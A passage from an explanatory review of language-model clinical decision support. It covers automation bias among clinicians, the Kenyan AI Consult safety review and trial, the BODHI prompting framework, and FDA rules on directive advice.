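In half of the conditions, participants saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own, and in the other half they saw it afterwards. The researchers counted participants as fully deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanations, showing the advice first raised the share who were fully deferential by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy did not differ by order for physicians or other participants.

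The measure of deference is crude because each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would miss both of two such images 78% of the time, and could be counted as deferential. This can't easily explain a difference between the two orders, but it makes the size of that difference uncertain. The published abstract, listed by Stanford University, concludes only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

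Some evidence also supports giving advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given before they had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Anchoring is useful when the suggestion is right, so whether advice should come before clinicians form their own view depends on how often the tool is right and whether clinicians who have already made up their minds will reconsider.

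Neither of these experiments isolated the effect of tone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound confident, but they did not test a more cautiously worded version.

### How strong is automation bias?

The most striking figures on automation bias come from an experiment that did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

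Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The setting probably made the bias stronger than usual, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made sure participants had reason to trust the tool before it failed. According to the review, none of the studies it identified tested whether the fluent language of a generative model makes automation bias worse.

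Clinicians can abandon right answers in a small share of all their decisions but a large share of those where the advice is wrong. In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one, but these reversals made up only 3% of all decisions (23 of 736). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the 7% does not show that pathologists are more resistant to wrong advice than the physicians in the CORA study.

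The AI estimates also caused more harmful changes than helpful ones in the pathology experiment, where experts corrected only 29 wrong judgements. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but the resulting estimates were less accurate.

Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed the basis for the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model-written lists of diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced that benefit. Less experienced doctors could therefore gain the most from a language model's advice but may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

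### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenyan clinics

In real clinics, unlike in all these experiments, clinicians have a patient in front of them and limited time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers the first version of AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool that Penda Health added to its patient records in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. They had to press a button to get advice and could ignore it.

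A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters, all from the option that gave several paragraphs of feedback. They compared the clinician's first notes, the tool's reply and the final notes. The reviewers judged that 99% of replies agreed with local guidelines and 86% were helpful.

Fifty replies contained fabricated or clinically inaccurate content. Fourteen of these involved a misidentified drug or a misread abbreviation. In one, GPT-4o expanded "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Another eight contradicted the notes, for example by ruling out signs of dehydration when the clinician had written nothing about them. Only seven replies did not suit the patient's circumstances or the resources described in the notes.

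The reviewers considered 115 replies potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously so. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 encounters, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. They followed at least some of it in 67 cases (58%). Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

Good advice seems to have had less influence. In 547 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a safety concern, such as an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians removed the risk in their final notes in 67 of these and reduced it in 51, although the paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118. In another 362, the tool gave helpful advice but the clinician kept the risky plan.

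According to the paper, clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. The 22% appears to be the 118 improvements divided by all 547 encounters with an initial concern. The figure is about 25% if the denominator includes only encounters in which the tool offered useful help.

The contrast may arise because clinicians often changed nothing in response to the advice, rather than because they were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls, and that most involved the tool endorsing or failing to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice in those cases, but as having ignored good advice if the tool had pointed out the mistake.

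Inaction alone could therefore produce the pattern. If nobody at a clinic read the tool's replies, and the tool approved five bad plans and criticised twenty others, the clinicians would still appear to adopt all of its harmful advice and none of its good advice. Penda's clinicians did read some of the replies, but the tool led to no change in the notes in 62% of encounters. The re-examination did not cover the 78 less serious cases, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from inaction.

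Even then, the tool could do harm, because a clinician with doubts about a plan may stop looking for problems once the tool endorses it. But a wrong endorsement needs a different remedy from a wrong instruction, since softer wording would not reveal a mistake that the tool's response left out.

Some clinicians handled the advice well. When a 25-year-old woman came in with a runny nose, the tool flagged that her blood count suggested anaemia, and the clinician added this to the final notes. In another case, the clinician rejected an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

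### The trial of the later version

The review had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the tool helped or harmed patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial of AI Consult 2.0 at the same 16 clinics. This version, which used GPT-4o's May 2025 release, checked the notes automatically and showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. It was also instructed to give advice in line with Kenyan guidelines.

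Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. They defined treatment failure as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
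|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the rate was lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly distributed. For example, one clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

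The notes improved much more clearly. Better notes may reflect better decisions, but the software also let clinicians copy suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan could look more complete even if care barely changed. The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues found a similar gap between the assessments of physicians who read the notes and those who saw the patients. Rates of appropriate antibiotic use did not differ detectably between the two Kenyan groups, although patients in the AI group spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics.

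The trial found no serious event that reviewers attributed to the tool. It was too small to rule out rare harms.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also examined the 1,000 replies that had come with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%).

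Clinicians followed at least part of the advice, which was mostly safe, in 77% of cases, yet they made unjustified decisions in 72%. The main fault in these decisions was too little use of safe advice. Only 82 replies were unsafe or neutral, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions came after advice that the panel had rated safe. Even if the panel had faulted every clinician who followed the advice completely, there would still be at least 439 unjustified decisions in which a clinician ignored safe advice or followed only part of it.

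The panel's reviewers had the records but had not seen the patients, and a clinician might have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as the patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. The panel also looked only at red alerts, so the 71.6% is a poor guide to decisions in ordinary consultations.

### Why ignoring good advice is also a failure

The difference between following bad advice and ignoring good advice matters to anyone deciding whether a tool is safe enough to install. A clinician who follows bad advice may cause harm that would not have happened without the tool, but one who ignores good advice leaves the patient no worse off than if the tool had not been there.

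A woman who receives an unsafe drug is in the same danger whether the tool suggested it or the clinician chose it and dismissed a warning. In the second case, the information that could have protected her was already on the screen. The clinic has also paid for the tool and spent time on its alerts without getting the intended benefit.

Ignoring good advice can do more harm overall than following bad advice, because good advice is more common. In the 2024 review, clinicians continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance in 362 encounters and adopted harmful advice in 67. The harmful advice would do more damage in total only if the average harmful reply were more than five times as damaging as the average missed warning. That is possible, since a single fatal dose could outweigh many missed reminders, but the reviewers found no patient whom the harmful advice had injured.

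The same problem may explain why a capable model doesn't always help doctors perform better. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. Some physicians may have dismissed its correct answers or failed to ask the questions that would have produced them.

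Clinicians who have learned to skip a tool's suggestions of unavailable drugs, as Penda's staff may have done, could also skip an important warning beside them. Telling staff to be more sceptical could prevent some of the 67 harmful adoptions but add to the 362 missed warnings, so a clinic would have to count both to find out whether the change helps.

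## What reduces these faults?

Asking clinicians to be more sceptical has drawbacks, so most remedies are meant to improve the advice itself. The easiest is to change the prompt. In the colorectal study, telling GPT-5 to consider the evidence corrected most of its overly firm wording. Getting a model to withhold advice until it has the facts takes more elaborate instructions.

### Making the model ask first

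BODHI (balanced, open-minded, diagnostic, humble and inquisitive) is a framework that makes a model look for gaps in a case before it gives advice. Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. BODHI uses only prompts, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, the model handles each case in two passes. First it classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. Then it writes its reply to the clinician, using one of four approaches. The choice depends on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. The project's website, MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, arranges the approaches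 in a grid:

| | Routine case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert |

For the metformin question, the first pass should identify two missing details, an earlier eGFR and whether the man is acutely ill. The reply could then include questions about both and provisionally suggest the lower dose if he is well.

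Arslan and colleagues tried BODHI on two small OpenAI models with 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the hardest part of the HealthBench test. They ran each case five times and measured the quality of the replies and the number of questions.

| Result | GPT-4.1-mini alone | GPT-4.1-mini with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an appropriate clarifying question | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
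| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

BODHI instructs the model to ask questions, so the jump to a rate of 97.3% mainly shows that GPT-4.1-mini followed the instruction. The gain in quality matters more, but part of it may come from the questions, because HealthBench gives credit for seeking missing context. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in nearly three-quarters of its replies, yet its quality score barely changed.

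Communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points in both models. The researchers see this as an expected drawback of caution, since a hedged reply with questions in it sounds less polished. They also suspect that the benchmark penalises the behaviour they want. That may be right, but a clinician who has to search the reply for the answer might agree with the lower scores.

The paper also reports enormous effect sizes, which are easy to misread. Cohen's d divides the average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary:

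d = (average with BODHI − average without it) / standard deviation

GPT-4.1-mini's quality score rose by 16.6 points, with an effect size (d) of 11.56; by convention, 0.8 is large. These figures imply a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores for 200 different cases would almost certainly vary far more than that, so the calculation probably used the averages of the five runs. If so, the high d means that the gain was repeatable, but it gives little idea of how much a typical reply improved.

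Both models were also weak to begin with. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, more than twice GPT-4.1-mini's score with BODHI, although the two tests may not have used the same cases. A framework that helps a weak model could add much less to a strong one.

Needless questions take up clinicians' time. Suppose 30 of every 100 queries lack an essential fact, and a model asks a question in 97 of the 100, regardless of which are incomplete. About 29 of its questions would be necessary and 68 would not. Clinicians who have learned to click past alerts could learn to skip the model's questions too.

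A model needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty to ask questions only when it matters. BODHI relies on the model for that estimate, and some models, such as Mistral-7B, are very poor at it. Guo and colleagues saw the same broad pattern each time they varied their instructions in preliminary tests, so they doubt that a prompt can easily fix models' reluctance to decline. They used multiple-choice questions, while BODHI used open-ended cases. The two results are compatible because a prompt can make a model ask more often without making it better at recognising when it needs to.

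In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), co-author Maximin Lange describes BODHI as a research framework that his team has tested only on written cases. The team plans to try it with clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

### Limiting the model's task

Developers can reduce unrequested advice by giving the language model a narrower task. In the system for pain after abdominal surgery, Wang and colleagues prohibited the language model from giving diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal claims. They also gave it only the patient's measurements, the predicted risk and each factor's contribution to that risk, and checked every explanation by hand.

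The safeguards compensate for one another's weaknesses. A model without access to the patient's notes has fewer facts to misuse, but it still has medical knowledge from its training, so it needs instructions about what to leave out. Models don't always follow instructions, so someone has to check the text.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how well this worked. They did not report how many explanations broke the rules, and they did not compare their model with an unrestricted one. A narrow role alone is probably not enough, since unrequested advice also appeared in the cancer-nursing drafts and the Swedish heart-failure explanations.

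The ban on causal claims is particularly hard to keep. The paper's own table lists the 61-year-old woman's rapidly rising pain as "the dominant driver". The statistical analysis showed only that the rise contributed most to the prediction, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the rise would cause the poor pain relief.

Limiting a language model's task also can't improve a poor prediction. The researchers had defined poor pain relief as either a high pain score at 24 hours or a need for extra painkillers. When they used the pain score alone, AdaBoost, one of their main statistical models, became much worse at ranking patients by risk. Its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.799 to 0.566. A language model could explain such a prediction fluently and accurately, but the clinician wouldn't see how weak the prediction was unless the developers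 had included that information.

A system given the narrow task of explaining a prediction doesn't help the clinician decide what to do about it. A 72-year-old man in the study had a predicted risk of 55.8%, which the system attributed to persistent moderate pain, his age and his low body weight. His doctor still had to decide whether to change his painkillers. A strict limit can also add to harmful omissions, such as failing to ask whether the patient is acutely ill.

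### Refining prompts with clinicians

Some faults arise because the tool doesn't suit the work, and developers may not notice them until clinicians complain. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose developers made clinicians' complaints part of the design process. The system wrote questions for patients to take to their doctors, based on recent laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs.

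GPT-4o wrote the first questions from the anonymised records of three older patients. Family physicians judged whether each question was clearly phrased and clinically valid. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how much it mattered to the patient's health, how likely patients were to ask it in primary care, and how willing they themselves would be to answer it. The researchers interviewed the physicians, looked for recurring points in the transcripts and rewrote the prompt. They repeated the review twice, adding three patients each time, and in the last round also tried LLaMA 3.2, an open-weight model small enough to run on local computers. The three rounds produced 486 questions.

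He and colleagues report that the questions became clearer and that fewer were clinically irrelevant. By the third round, the scores for clear phrasing were close to the maximum. The physicians still disagreed on the other measures. GPT-4o's average score for appropriateness ranged from 3.02 to 4.67 across physicians, a much wider gap than the one between the two models, so a single prompt may not suit every doctor.

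It is hard to tell how much the new prompts helped, because the patients changed between rounds and the physicians who suggested improvements also judged the results. In a stronger test, other physicians would compare questions from the first and last prompts for the same patients, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

Clinicians' approval also didn't guarantee that patients would find the questions useful. When 134 adults with chronic conditions rated 30 of GPT-4o's questions, 25 scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for being understandable, but only 19 did for being useful. Nurses or clinical officers may likewise need to rate the advice from tools built for them, since they could find it unhelpful even if a panel of doctors approved it.

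*Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management* compared language models' medical advice before and after the researchers corrected the prompt. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.76 for accuracy and 0.48 for practicality. Its safety score rose by 0.19, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V2.5 improved on every measure, and its safety score rose from 3.33 to 4.24. The statistics appear to rest on just 21 scores per model for each prompt, so they are better evidence that correcting a prompt can help than of how much it helps.

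Refinement can also make advice worse if the people guiding it ask for the wrong thing, as the NHS medication team may have done by asking for decisive answers. Reviewers who reward only completeness could likewise encourage unrequested advice.

### Supplying local information

Better instructions can't prevent infeasible recommendations if the model has no information about what the clinic can do. Developers could add the formulary, the local protocol and the current stock list to the prompt. Alternatively, an ordinary program could check each drug and test in the finished reply against those lists and mark any that are unavailable.

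The second method doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but the program has to match names correctly. If the reply contains "empagliflozin" but the stock list has the drug only under a brand name, a crude check would wrongly report that the pharmacy has none. The program also can't easily choose a substitute, while a model with the full list could.

Even modest improvements in the feasibility of each step would help with long plans. In a ten-step plan, raising the chance that each step is possible from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of completing the plan from 35% to 82%.

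The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The Kenyan vignette study and the later version of AI Consult both used prompts that mentioned local guidelines, but neither test measured the separate effect of those instructions or the effect of adding a stock list.

Newer models may make better use of such information. On a part of HealthBench that physicians had validated, OpenAI found that GPT-4o failed to adjust for global health context in 13.7% of cases. The rate was 5.3% for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.0% for the version that reasons before answering. But a model with no failures on this benchmark might still recommend a drug that had just run out.

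Someone also has to keep the lists up to date. An old list could lead a model to rule out a drug that arrived that morning, and the clinician might have no reason to question the advice. Leaving every unavailable option out of the reply could also hide the need for a referral, as in the meningitis example. Marking the test "not available here" would keep that information in the reply.

### The US rule on directive advice

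US law gives developers another reason to avoid commands. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which may need FDA clearance or approval before it is sold. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts decision support that meets all four of its criteria. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them.

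| To be exempt, the software must | Example that fits | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals | Using one blood glucose result from the record | Analysing readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | Using diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines | Using information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
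| 3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options in order of priority | A specific output or directive |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis for the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Naming the guideline and the patient facts that match it | Advice for a decision too urgent to allow such a review |

The third criterion deals most directly with imperative wording. "Stop metformin immediately" would fail it, but a list of options for the clinician to consider, including halving the dose and stopping the drug, could meet it. The crisis-line experiment gives this distinction some support. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so similar software for patients remains a device.

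The fourth criterion could reduce other faults. The FDA recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data, which would have alerted the clinical officer to the lack of an earlier eGFR. It also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. But the CORA study suggests that a clinician can review the basis for advice and still be misled.

### One recommendation instead of a list

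The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about single recommendations. It classed software as a device if the software gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options or complete information to consider (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

The FDA removed that passage on January 6, 2026. Under the new version, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29. A March webinar by two FDA officials, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), presented the same policy. The FDA website still listed the January version in September.

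The main argument for the change is that the old rule made developers invent alternatives even when guidelines clearly favoured one course. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, attributes this argument to critics of the rule, some of whom also doubted that the law supported such conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) names the chairman of the Senate health committee among the critics of the 2022 approach.

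A tool that had to offer several options might, for example, list continuing metformin beside stopping it for a patient whose eGFR is too low for the drug. Lists also don't necessarily make clinicians more careful, judging by the limited evidence from the experiment with radiologists.

The FDA's discussion of this criterion never defines "clinically appropriate". It gives seven examples of software that would benefit from the new policy, and some apply the phrase loosely. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but more than one antibiotic is often suitable for an infection. Another produces a whole treatment plan for cognitive impairment. An example about diagnosis comes closest to providing a test, since it allows a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

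That test is hard to apply to a language model, because the number of reasonable options varies from question to question. The model's own judgement is also a weak guide to that number. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a 2026 study of 21 models on 29 written cases, in which the models were usually good at naming the final diagnosis but much worse at keeping a broad range of possibilities open. A model that settles on one diagnosis too early would give the single answer that the policy allows, but only because it had stopped considering alternatives.

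The limits on urgency are unclear too. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can benefit from the policy, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't specify a cutoff between the two. The postoperative pain system uses scores from the first eight hours to predict pain relief at 24 hours, so its makers would face that question if they sold it in the United States.

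Gonzalez and Newberger also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and suggested diagnoses can mislead clinicians if nobody has properly validated them. Developers worry that the FDA could start enforcing the requirements without any change in the law, because it has only chosen not to enforce them.

The new policy also gives only limited support for phrasing advice as commands. In all seven examples, a health professional considers or reviews the output before anyone acts on it. If the man in the metformin case had lactic acidosis, stopping the drug at once would be the only appropriate option. But software intended for such an emergency would still be a device, because the clinician would have too little time to review the basis for its advice.
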